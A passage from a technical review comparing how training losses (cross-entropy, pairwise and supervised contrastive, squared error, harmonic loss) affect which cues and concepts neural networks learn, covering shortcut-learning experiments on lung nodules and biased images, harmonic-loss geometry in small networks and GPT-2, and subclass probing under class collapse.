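A network could therefore use the outline, the brightness of the nodule or the brightness of the whole image. Whole-image brightness can differ even when the nodules are equally bright, because smooth nodules cover more of the dark background. When all nodules have a brightness of 150, images of benign nodules average 114 and images of malignant ones average 110.

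### The pairwise contrastive loss

Cross-entropy scores one image at a time. The contrastive loss scores a pair of images by the distance $d$ between their activations:

$$L = \begin{cases} d^2 & \text{if the images share a class} \\ \max(0,\; m-d)^2 & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

The margin $m$ is the distance beyond which two images of different classes no longer add to the loss. Baltatzis and colleagues set it to 1. Two malignant nodules at a distance of 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while a malignant and a benign nodule at the same distance add 0.36. The loss is zero when all images of each class share one point and the points for the two classes are at least 1 apart, so it too favours within-class collapse. Unlike cross-entropy, it directly penalises every difference between the activations of two malignant nodules.

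Both networks were versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998. The researchers trained the whole network at once with cross-entropy. For the contrastive loss, they first trained only the hidden layers (the encoder), using pairs from each batch of 32 images, then froze the encoder and trained a classifier on top of it with cross-entropy. Each experiment used 200 images from the training distribution (170 for training and 30 for validation) and another 200 for each test.

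### Reversing the brightness

In the main experiment, malignant nodules had a brightness of 180 and benign ones 160. With these values, the average brightness of the whole image was 117 for both classes, so a network could no longer use it to tell them apart. The network could still use either the nodule's outline or its brightness, and it was impossible to tell which from training accuracy.

Two test sets help distinguish networks that rely on a nodule's outline from those that rely on its brightness. In the first, malignant nodules are still brighter than benign ones, at 190 compared with 150. In the second, these values are swapped. A network that relies on outline should do well on both sets, while one that relies on brightness should get nearly everything right on the first and nearly everything wrong on the second.

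The cross-entropy network scored 0.96 with the original order and 0.94 with the reversed one. The contrastive network scored 1.00 and 0.27. Baltatzis and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy network had learned the nodule's outline and the contrastive network its brightness. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, are consistent with this. The cross-entropy network was most sensitive to pixels around the nodule's border, and the contrastive network to pixels at the nodule's centre.

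The paper also gives separate accuracies for malignant and benign nodules. From these we can work out how often each network answered "malignant" for each combination of outline and brightness:

| Test nodule | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Spiky, 190 | 94% | 100% |
| Spiky, 150 | 90% | 1% |
| Smooth, 190 | 2% | 47% |
| Smooth, 150 | 2% | 0% |

Brightness made almost no difference to the cross-entropy network's classifications. The contrastive network's results are less clear-cut than the researchers' conclusion suggests. At a brightness of 190, that network classified every spiky nodule as malignant but fewer than half of the smooth ones. Since those nodules were equally bright, their outline, or something correlated with it, such as size, must also have affected the classification.

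Baltatzis and colleagues don't explain why the contrastive loss should favour brightness. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that this loss penalises distances within a class. The random bending gives every spiky nodule a slightly different outline, while brightness hardly varies within a class. Activations that depend only on brightness would therefore make it easier to bring images of the same class together.

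### When whole-image brightness gives the class away

In the other two experiments, the cross-entropy network did not rely mainly on the outline. In one, all training nodules had a brightness of 150, so malignant images were slightly darker overall (110 compared with 114). Both networks scored 1.00 on test images that kept this order, with malignant nodules at 130 and benign ones at 170. When the researchers swapped these values, the cross-entropy network's score fell to 0.62 and the contrastive network's to 0.15.

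The contrastive network failed more completely than the cross-entropy network. On the swapped images, the cross-entropy network still recognised 87% of the malignant nodules, but it called 63% of the benign ones malignant. It seems to have combined the outline with the overall brightness. The contrastive network recognised 30% of the malignant nodules and called every benign one malignant, which is close to what a network using only overall brightness would do.

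The remaining experiment differed from the main one only in the brightness of benign training nodules, which was lowered from 160 to 150. Cross-entropy's accuracy on the reversed test set dropped from 0.94 to 0.59. The change brings back a difference of about 3 points in whole-image brightness (117 compared with 114) and widens the difference in nodule brightness from 20 to 30. Either difference could have led the network to rely less on the outline. Baltatzis and colleagues did not train a contrastive network on these images, so we don't know whether cross-entropy would still have had an advantage.

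### Other possible explanations

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. With 200 test images, the sampling error on an accuracy of 0.27 is about 0.03, so the choice of test images can't explain the gap between the two networks, but the choice of starting weights might. Other aspects of training can also change which cue a network uses. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small convolutional network learned to name shapes whose texture usually matched the shape. When shape and texture conflicted, it named the shape correctly 5.6% of the time after normal training, and 81.2% of the time if training had started with random textures. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that, on collages of a digit and a photograph, changing only the network's activation function could change which of the two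 it relied on.

The two networks also differed in more than the loss. The researchers trained the cross-entropy network all at once, so every layer could keep changing, but they trained the contrastive network's encoder first and froze it before fitting the classifier. A closer comparison would train both encoders first, freeze both and fit the same kind of classifier to each. The choice of margin also could not have helped the contrastive network learn the outline, because the researchers chose it on validation images with the same brightness values as the training images, where brightness worked just as well as the outline.

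The tests measured which cue each network used, but not which cues were available in its encoder. Testing availability would require fitting an outline probe to each encoder, using images in which outline and brightness vary independently. The researchers instead plotted the last hidden layer along its two main directions of variation, which shows how prominent a cue is. In the contrastive network, the reversed images of each class fell near the training images of the other class. The outline was probably still readable to some degree in another direction, because the network's classifier, which received only the frozen activations, gave different answers for spiky and smooth nodules of the same brightness.

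### Choosing the pairs

Whether a contrastive loss makes a network more reliant on brightness, or any other misleading cue, depends largely on which pairs it compares. Baltatzis and colleagues paired images by class alone, and in their training images all nodules of a class had about the same brightness, so the loss never pulled the representations of a bright and a dark malignant nodule together. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes related limits of contrastive losses on biased data, which can remain even when the training loss looks fully minimised.

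Some methods choose or weight the pairs to counter this. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, gives extra weight to pairs that share a class but differ in the misleading cue. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier method, Correct-n-Contrast. It uses a first network to predict which images follow the cue, then pulls together images of the same class for which the predictions differ. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue where a network does worst. For recognising blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, Correct-n-Contrast scored 81.1% and ordinary cross-entropy scored 72.8%. On Waterbirds, where the background is the misleading cue, Correct-n-Contrast scored 68.0% and cross-entropy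 scored 70.8%.

### Six losses on biased digits, objects and faces

Bangaru, Baru and Chakravarthula (2022), in *Interpreting Bias in the Neural Networks*, compared losses that score one image at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 three times with each of six losses on coloured digits, corrupted CIFAR-10 images and faces. In each dataset, a misleading cue agreed with the class in most training images, and about 5% of the images went against it. Four of the losses show the pattern:

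| Loss | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 95.3 ± 1.2 | 34.4 ± 1.8 | 57.0 ± 2.4 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 93.8 ± 1.7 | 32.5 ± 4.3 | 54.4 ± 1.8 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 93.0 ± 1.0 | 25.3 ± 2.6 | 55.7 ± 1.6 |
| Squared error on logits | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 34.8 ± 1.4 | 49.7 ± 2.5 |

Bangaru and colleagues recommend softmax cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood for biased data, but their results support this only weakly. The differences on digits are about as large as the variation between runs, and the face task has two classes, so all the scores are close to guessing. The clearest gap is on CIFAR-10, between two versions of squared error. Squared error did as well as cross-entropy when applied to the logits, but much worse when applied to the softmax probabilities, where the gradient almost vanishes for images that the network gets confidently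 wrong. It's also unclear how negative log-likelihood differed from softmax cross-entropy in practice, because the paper's formula takes the logarithm of the network's raw output, which is undefined when that output is negative.

Low accuracy doesn't show that a network relied on the cue either, since it may have learned less. Bangaru and colleagues compared each network's layers with one another using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two layers' activations that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. We can't determine from these comparisons whether any layer represents colour or digit shape.

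### Does cross-entropy itself favour misleading cues?

Puli and colleagues argue that cross-entropy leads a network to rely on an unreliable property even when another property determines the class completely. They built a task in which each example has 300 inputs and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. One input always equals the label, another is ten times larger but has the right sign only 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. A linear model trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers reversed the unreliable input's relationship with the label.

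Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow, so training moves a linear model towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The reliable input needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin, but the larger, unreliable input needs only 0.1. The model can use the noise to fit the remaining tenth of the examples, and Puli and colleagues proved that this solution can have smaller weights overall than one based on the reliable input.

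They propose losses that stop rewarding larger margins past a threshold, so that all examples end up with similar margins. One loss adds a penalty on the squared output to cross-entropy. Squared error also fits their definition, since it is lowest at a fixed output. Across four such losses, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These are averages of only two runs. Changing the learning rate and weight decay changed cross-entropy's score on CelebA by more than 20 points, more than any of the new losses gained.

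Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that large margins are the main cause. They analysed a linear model trained with squared error on data that form clusters, most of which follow the misleading cue. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the weight given to a cluster's direction has the size

$$w = \frac{\pi r}{\sigma^2 + \pi r^2}$$

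where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $r$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With $r = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. So squared error also favours the common cue, but mainly when examples vary a lot within each cluster.

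This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' proof, because their task includes an input that gives the label without noise. A model can give every example exactly the same margin by using that input alone. No linear model can do this in Lim and colleagues' noisier data, where the misleading cue helps to reduce the remaining error.

Lim and colleagues also trained networks with cross-entropy, squared error and cross-entropy with the output penalty. The loss made almost no difference to test accuracy, which was about 92% on coloured digits, 82% on Waterbirds and 95% on CelebA. These are averages over the whole test set, so accuracy on the worst group in CelebA could still have differed between losses. Lim and colleagues used one fixed learning rate and weight decay, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned these settings for each loss, using worst-group accuracy on validation images. Pretraining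 had a clearer effect. On pictures of cats and dogs in which fur colour was the misleading cue, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with cross-entropy relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal.

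## Cross-entropy against harmonic loss on digits, arithmetic and GPT-2

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed harmonic loss partly to make networks easier to interpret. Networks trained with it often arrange what they learn in simpler geometric patterns than networks trained with cross-entropy. Nearly all the evidence is about how prominent or compact these patterns are. In the one test that used probes, the two losses gave about the same results.

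### Distances instead of dot products

Under cross-entropy, the score of a class is the product of the activations $x$ with that class's weight vector. Harmonic loss uses the distance between them instead, and the probability of a class is proportional to an inverse power of that distance:

$$d_k = \|w_k - x\|, \qquad p_k = \frac{d_k^{-n}}{\sum_j d_j^{-n}}, \qquad L = -\log p_c$$

The researchers choose the exponent $n$ before training. A larger $n$ gives the nearest class a larger share of the probability.

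Suppose a network has only two penultimate activations and three classes, with class vectors at (0, 0) for zebra, (3, 0) for horse and (1, 4) for dog. A zebra photograph with activations (1, 0) is at distances of 1, 2 and 4 from them. With $n = 1$, the inverse distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. The probability of zebra is therefore 1/1.75, or 57%, and the loss is 0.56. The table shows what happens as the activations move to the left:

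| Activations | Distance to zebra, horse, dog | Probability of zebra | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 | 57% | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5, 2.5, 4.03 | 76% | 0.28 |
| (0, 0) | 0, 3, 4.12 | 100% | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | 2, 5, 5 | 56% | 0.59 |

In the last row, the photograph is further from the horse and dog vectors than before, but it has overshot the zebra vector and the loss has risen again. Harmonic loss reaches zero at a finite point, where the activations coincide with the class vector. Cross-entropy has no such point, because larger gaps between the logits always lower the loss.

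Multiplying all the activations and class vectors by the same number doesn't change the harmonic probabilities, because they depend only on the ratios of the distances. Larger weights therefore bring no benefit in themselves. When Baek and colleagues trained a single layer to separate the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the size of the weights levelled off under harmonic loss but kept growing under cross-entropy.

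The class vectors also end up near the centres of their classes. Write $d_{ik}$ for the distance from example $i$ to class vector $w_k$, and $p_{ik}$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = n\sum_{i \in k}\frac{1-p_{ik}}{d_{ik}^2}\,(w_k - x_i)\;-\;n\sum_{i \notin k}\frac{p_{ik}}{d_{ik}^2}\,(w_k - x_i)$$

The first sum pulls the class vector towards examples of its own class, and the second pushes it away from examples of other classes. If the second sum is negligible, the equation holds when $w_k$ is a weighted average of the examples in its class. Baek and colleagues' proof relies on this approximation, which is good when each example lies much closer to its own class vector than to the others.

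### What this implies for linear probes

Harmonic loss also favours within-class collapse, because it is zero only when every training example sits exactly on its class vector. But any set of distinct class vectors allows a loss of zero, whereas cross-entropy with weight decay favours equal spacing between classes. A network trained with harmonic loss could therefore place cars closer to trucks than to cats.

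This freedom can make a linear probe fail, for example when four class vectors lie at the corners of a square. Baek and colleagues tested a similar case, with one class at the origin and four others around it. The harmonic layer classified all five points correctly, but no linear probe could separate the middle point from the other four.

Their cross-entropy layer failed on these points, apparently because it had no bias. An ordinary final layer with a bias can make the same decisions as a harmonic one, because its logits can be set to $2w_k \cdot x - \|w_k\|^2$, which is largest for the class vector $w_k$ nearest to $x$. Baek and colleagues expect cross-entropy to do better on tasks that require linear separability.

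### Handwritten digits

The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Baek and colleagues trained a single linear layer from the 784 pixels to the 10 classes, for 10 passes through the data. The layer reached 92.50% test accuracy with cross-entropy and 92.49% with harmonic loss.

Under harmonic loss, the 784 weights for each digit formed a recognisable picture of that digit, with values close to zero around the border. The cross-entropy weights formed no clear picture, and many at the border were well away from zero.

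Both findings follow from the position of the class vectors. The inputs are raw pixels, so the centre of the class "3" is roughly the average image of a 3, and the average border pixel is blank. Cross-entropy has little effect on the border weights. If a pixel is zero in every image, its weight doesn't affect the logits and stays near its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it.

This network's weights are easier to read under harmonic loss. But it has no hidden layer, so a concept probe would have to use the pixels, which are the same for both losses. The experiment therefore can't show whether harmonic loss changes the concepts in hidden representations.

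### Lattices, circles and trees

Baek and colleagues then trained small networks on five tasks with a known mathematical structure:

- **Lattice:** given three points on a 5 × 5 grid, name the fourth point that completes a parallelogram.
- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 31.
- **Equivalence:** decide whether two numbers below 40 leave the same remainder when divided by 5.
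- **Family tree:** given a node in a binary tree of 127 nodes, name its parent, grandparent or sibling.
- **Permutations:** give the result of applying two reorderings of four objects one after the other.

The network receives each number, grid point or node as an arbitrary symbol and learns an embedding for it, a list of 16 numbers. The input contains no information about which grid points are neighbours, so any grid in the embeddings comes from training. Baek and colleagues used a plain network with two hidden layers (an MLP) and a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each with both losses, using 20 random seeds and a harmonic exponent of 1.

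They measured how much of the embeddings' variance lies along the two main directions of variation. On the lattice task, this share averaged 76% for transformers trained with cross-entropy. With harmonic loss it was 99% or 100% in every run, for transformers and MLPs alike, and the embeddings formed the 5 × 5 grid. Averaging the 20 runs for each of the other tasks gives:

| Task | MLP, cross-entropy | MLP, harmonic | Transformer, cross-entropy | Transformer, harmonic |
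|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 47% | 87% | 60% | 69% |
| Equivalence | 95% | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| Family tree | 29% | 51% | 25% | 40% |
| Permutations | 38% | 43% | 33% | 36% |

The natural structure for modular addition is a circle. If the numbers from 0 to 30 sit at equal steps around it, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. In 14 of the 20 harmonic MLPs, the two main directions explained 100% of the variance in the embeddings, which formed a clean circle. In the other six, they explained between 51% and 61%. No cross-entropy MLP exceeded 63%. The remaining variance may also reflect structure, since a network can place the numbers on a second circle with steps of a different size.

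Of the four combinations of network and loss, only the MLP trained with harmonic loss arranged the family tree in a recognisable tree shape, and the two plotted directions captured only about half the variance. For permutations, harmonic loss has a higher average than cross-entropy in MLPs because of a few runs, but the median is about 38% for both losses. In the clearest of those runs, the 24 permutations formed six tight groups of four that match a known algebraic structure.

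On the equivalence task, two directions explain more of the embedding variance for the cross-entropy MLP than for the harmonic one. Baek and colleagues still prefer the harmonic embeddings, because the cross-entropy groups were stretched out rather than compact. This is reasonable, but it means that the share of variance in two directions doesn't measure quality. Five equally spaced groups need four dimensions, so two directions would explain only half the variance even if every group had shrunk to a point.

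These results all concern how prominently and compactly the networks represent concepts. Baek and colleagues didn't fit probes to recover a grid point's row or a node's depth in the tree. A network that adds correctly has to keep the numbers distinct whichever loss it is trained with, and a probe can often recover a property that accounts for little of the variance.

The comparison also doesn't control for performance on new examples. The harmonic networks needed about as much training data as the cross-entropy ones or less, and on modular addition the cross-entropy MLPs often fitted the training examples long before they could solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The cross-entropy MLPs' embeddings may have been less regular partly because these networks had memorised more. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in one case study strong weight decay eventually got a cross-entropy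 MLP to solve new examples, but its circle was still only approximate and explained far less than the total variance.

Harmonic loss replaces the dot products in cross-entropy with distances, and the softmax with an inverse-power formula. To find out which change matters, Baek and colleagues tested each one separately in the MLPs. On the lattice task, either change was enough to produce the full effect. On modular addition, each made the circle somewhat cleaner, but only the combination brought the explained variance close to 100%.

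### GPT-2

The paper's largest comparison of representations used GPT-2 small, a language model with about 128 million parameters. A language model's classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next, so it has tens of thousands of class vectors. Baek and colleagues trained one model with each loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 10,000 steps, or about 4.9 billion tokens. The final validation loss was 3.159 with cross-entropy and 3.146 with harmonic loss.

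The harmonic model used an exponent of $n = 28$, roughly the square root of its 768 embedding dimensions. With so many dimensions, the distances between random points differ by only a few percent, so with $n = 1$ the classes would get almost equal probabilities. With $n = 28$, a class whose vector is 3.6% closer than another's gets about 2.8 times the probability.

To measure the geometry, Baek and colleagues took pairs of words with the same relation, such as "jump" and "jumped", and "fasten" and "fastened". If past tense is a consistent direction, the four embeddings should form a parallelogram. They projected the embeddings onto the two main directions of variation and computed

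$$\ell = \frac{\|E_{\text{jump}} + E_{\text{fastened}} - E_{\text{jumped}} - E_{\text{fasten}}\|}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical length of a projected embedding. A perfect parallelogram gives zero. They calculated this for 10,000 sets of four words and compared the distributions for twelve relations. The harmonic model had lower values for all twelve. Baek and colleagues present the difference as curves, without an average or an error bar.

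The formula can also give a low value when a relation has no clear direction. If "jump" and "jumped" shared one point, and "fasten" and "fastened" shared another, it would give zero even though the plot no longer showed tense. This doesn't seem to have happened with tense, because the harmonic model's parallelograms were closer to rectangles, while the cross-entropy model's were nearly flat. But with capitalisation in the sixth layer, harmonic loss tended to place the lower-case and upper-case versions of a word on top of each other along the two main directions, while cross-entropy kept them apart. The sixth layer of the harmonic model also had more near-perfect parallelograms and more very poor ones.

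The two models differed in learning rate schedule as well as loss. The harmonic model's maximum learning rate was ten times higher (0.006 compared with 0.0006), and its warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to that maximum, was half as long. With only one model per loss, we can't tell how much of the difference in geometry comes from these settings or from chance. Each model also uses the same vectors as input embeddings and class vectors, so the loss acts directly on the vectors in the parallelogram test. The result is therefore less informative about hidden layers than it may seem.

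Baek and colleagues did probe the hidden activations for two properties: whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative sentiment, and whether it is linguistically acceptable. Their probe was a small network with 16 hidden units rather than a linear classifier. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds:

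| Property and layer | Cross-entropy | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, layer 0 | 76.2 ± 1.5 | 77.9 ± 1.1 |
| Sentiment, layer 6 | 79.9 ± 1.3 | 79.9 ± 1.7 |
| Acceptability, layer 0 | 73.9 ± 1.0 | 74.3 ± 1.0 |
| Acceptability, layer 6 | 78.2 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 4.2 |

The two models are about equal in the sixth layer, where the loss can affect a property only through the rest of the network. A linear probe might still show a difference, because a probe with hidden units can make up for a less convenient arrangement of the representation.

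Baek and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each loss. Accuracy was 75.08% with harmonic loss and 74.17% with cross-entropy. They didn't measure interpretability because nobody knows what the correct representation of a photograph is.

### Other distances

Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the modular addition experiment in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*. The two main directions explained about 20–30% of the variance in their cross-entropy MLPs and nearly 100% with harmonic loss, where the embeddings again formed a circle. Most of the other distance measures they tried gave a similar result, including cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference in any coordinate.

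They then moved on to images, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of Marathi sign language and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained an MLP, a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each, usually with three seeds. Their main measure of interpretability was again the concentration of variance, this time in the penultimate layer. The results for the original Euclidean distance are mixed:

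| Dataset and network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, harmonic | Variance in two directions, cross-entropy | Variance in two directions, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 97.8% | 98.3% | 59% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 84.3% | 91.9% | 26% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 26.2% | 11.9% | 29% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100, CNN | 38.0% | 24.1% | 46% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 39.9% | 28.6% | 10% | 84% |
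| Sign language, ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 99.84% | 45% | 28% |

On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was much more accurate in three of the four types of network, and none of the other distances beat it there either. The large advantage of harmonic loss on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a weak baseline, since a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy can usually exceed 90% accuracy on that dataset.

Cosine distance did best overall. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for cross-entropy, and 8 directions explained 90% of the variance. Cross-entropy needed 50, which seems to be the most that Miller-Golub and colleagues counted. Focal loss was almost as accurate as cosine distance (73.5%) but also needed 50, so better classification alone doesn't explain why cosine distance concentrates the variance in so few directions in this network.

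None of these image experiments used concept labels, so their concentrated variance isn't evidence of readable concepts. With Chebyshev distance, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 classified 90.5% of the images correctly, even though two directions explained 99.95% of its variance and one alone explained at least 90%. Ten equally spaced classes would need nine dimensions, so most of the geometry reflects something other than equal spacing between classes.

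Miller-Golub and colleagues also compared each new distance with the Euclidean one across 16 combinations of dataset and network. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference at the 5% level, either in accuracy or in the number of directions needed to account for 90% of the variance.

It is also unclear how many of their results concern harmonic loss in the strict sense. The main text gives the inverse-power formula, but the appendices describe output layers that apply a softmax to negative distances. With distances of 1, 2 and 4, the softmax gives the nearest class a probability of 71%, compared with 57% under the inverse-power formula. Doubling the distances raises the softmax probability to 88% but leaves the harmonic probability unchanged. With the softmax, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by moving the class vectors further apart, so the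 loss lacks the finite optimum that motivated Baek and colleagues' design.

For language, Miller-Golub and colleagues trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2 on OpenWebText, along with a GPT model that they describe as having about 2 billion parameters. In BERT and GPT-2, they found that cosine distance and Minkowski distance with an exponent of 2 concentrated more of the variance in five directions than cross-entropy or Euclidean distance did. In Qwen2, no distance gave what they considered a satisfactory trade-off. Minkowski distance with an exponent of 2 is the same as Euclidean distance, so any difference between those two must come from chance or from details of the code. Differences of that size between the other losses could have the same causes.

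## Concept and subclass probes on CIFAR and other small image datasets

The most direct way to test how the loss affects concepts would be to train one architecture on CelebA with cross-entropy, squared error and a contrastive loss, then probe every hidden layer for annotated properties such as "smiling". *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) probed layer by layer but didn't vary the loss. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared several losses but probed only the final layer, for finer object classes that the training labels had merged.

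Probing only one layer can be misleading. Konz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from different random starts on a tenth of ImageNet. They probed the networks for "snake", a concept that covers 17 of the training classes, and for a boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. The snake probe's accuracy rose all the way to the last layers, while the boundary probe's accuracy peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. A loss could therefore change which layer a concept is easiest to read from without removing the concept from the network.

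Both concepts have weaknesses as tests. The training labels already determine whether an image shows a snake. The boundary probe had only 20 validation images, so each image counts for 5 percentage points.

### The subclass test

A simpler test needs no new annotation. Researchers merge a dataset's fine classes into coarse ones, train a network on the coarse labels alone, then freeze it and fit a linear probe for the fine classes. For example, a network trained only to label CIFAR-10 images as "animal" or "vehicle" can be probed for "cat", "dog" and "truck", which are concepts that vary within a training class.

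If the subclasses are equally common, the label-only accuracy is the number of coarse classes divided by the number of fine ones. When ten fine classes are grouped into animals and vehicles, it is 20%, because the best strategy is to guess one fine class for every animal and another for every vehicle. CIFAR-100 has 20 official superclasses of five classes each, so its label-only accuracy is also 20%.

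The test covers only object categories. A network could keep cats apart from dogs and still lose "striped" or "outdoors".

### Why the supervised contrastive loss merges subclasses

Researchers have used the subclass test mostly to study the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020. Like the pairwise contrastive loss in the lung nodule experiment, it pulls images of the same class together, but it uses a softmax to compare each image with many others at once.

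Let $x_i$ be the activations of image $i$, scaled to length one, so that $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine similarity of two images. Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ images each. In the version that Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed, the loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{x_i\cdot x_k/\tau}}$$

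where $j$ runs over the other images of the same class, $k$ runs over all the images and $\tau$ is a temperature. The numerator rewards similarity to every image of the same class, including images of other subclasses. The denominator penalises similarity to all images.

These two pressures seem to conflict within a class, but the pull always wins. Let $s$ be an image's average similarity to the rest of its class, and $d$ its average similarity to images of other classes. Because the exponential function is convex,

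$$L_i \ge \log\left(e^{(1-s)/\tau} + (n-1) + (K-1)\,n\,e^{(d-s)/\tau}\right)$$

with equality when the similarities within each of the two groups are all the same. The bound falls as $s$ rises and as $d$ falls. The highest possible $s$ is 1, which requires all images of a class to have identical activations. The lowest possible average for $d$ also requires this. The sum of all the activation vectors can't have a negative squared length, so on average

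$$d \ge -\frac{1+(n-1)s}{(K-1)\,n}$$

and the right-hand side is lowest when $s = 1$. The optimum therefore has one point per class, with the points equally spaced. This is the same arrangement as in neural collapse, and the literature on contrastive learning calls the merging within each class "class collapse".

For example, suppose there is one photograph each of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, labelled only as animals or vehicles, and the temperature is 0.5. The loss is 2.86 if all four are equally far apart. It is 1.36 if the two photographs in each class have a similarity of 0.5 and the classes are as far apart as this allows. It is 0.71 if the two photographs in each class share a single point and the two classes' points are opposite each other.

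The supervised contrastive loss penalises differences between cats and dogs in every direction, including those that a classifier's final layer would ignore. This gives some reason to expect it to remove more subclass information than cross-entropy at the layer where it is applied.

### Subclass accuracy under cross-entropy and contrastive losses

Chen and colleagues tested this with a small vision transformer. They used two coarse classes for CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and for MNIST (digits below 5 and the rest), the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, and 67 coarse classes for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. They trained for 600 passes through the data, froze the network and fitted a linear probe for the fine classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy:

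| Training objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only accuracy | 20% | 20% | about 20% | 34% |
| Cross-entropy | 71.1% | 54.2% | 98.7% | 44.4% |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 95.4% | 43.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 77.6% | 60.5% | 98.4% | 44.9% |
| Supervised and self-supervised | 77.6% | 55.7% | 98.6% | 46.1% |

The self-supervised contrastive loss, often called InfoNCE, does not use class labels. It pulls together two altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops, and pushes all other photographs away.

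The supervised contrastive loss scored 19 points lower than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it made more than three times as many errors, although both losses scored high. It did slightly better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and about equally well on TinyImageNet. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which some subclasses were much rarer than others, cross-entropy scored 56.4% and the supervised contrastive loss scored 49.8%. On two further datasets, of bird species and dog breeds, the two losses differed by less than half a point.

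Chen and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the number of coarse classes, because collapse is easier to reach with two than with 20. This explanation fits the results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the two datasets also differ in how similar the merged classes are. A better test would vary the number of coarse classes within one dataset.

The supervised contrastive networks were still far from complete collapse, because their probes beat the label-only accuracy by a wide margin on most datasets. Differences in coarse-task accuracy also do not explain the large differences in subclass accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the supervised contrastive network told animals from vehicles with 96.5% accuracy and the self-supervised one with 97.7%, yet their subclass accuracies were 26 points apart.

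Chen and colleagues trained every contrastive transformer with a cross-entropy output at the same time, so the rows show what happened when they added a contrastive term to cross-entropy rather than replaced it. They also used label smoothing on the cross-entropy outputs, which may itself draw the images of a class together.

It's also unclear how much the scores vary between training runs. The paper reports five random seeds for the probing experiments, and most of the error margins are only 0.1 points. These margins may come from refitting the probe on one frozen network rather than from training five networks. The gap on CIFAR-10 is probably too large to be due to chance differences in the starting weights, but the 2-point gap on CIFAR-100 might not be.

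### Subclasses that survive apparent collapse

Ordinary classifiers can preserve much more subclass information than Chen and colleagues' cross-entropy network did. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs without regard to meaning. Airplanes shared a label with dogs, for example, and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it classified every training image correctly and the usual measures of neural collapse were close to zero.

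The images formed five tight clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To measure how much information had survived, Yang and colleagues used a procedure that needs no fine labels for training:

1. Flatten the activations of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together.
2. Split each merged class into two clusters.
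3. Treat the clusters as labels and fit a linear probe on the original activations.
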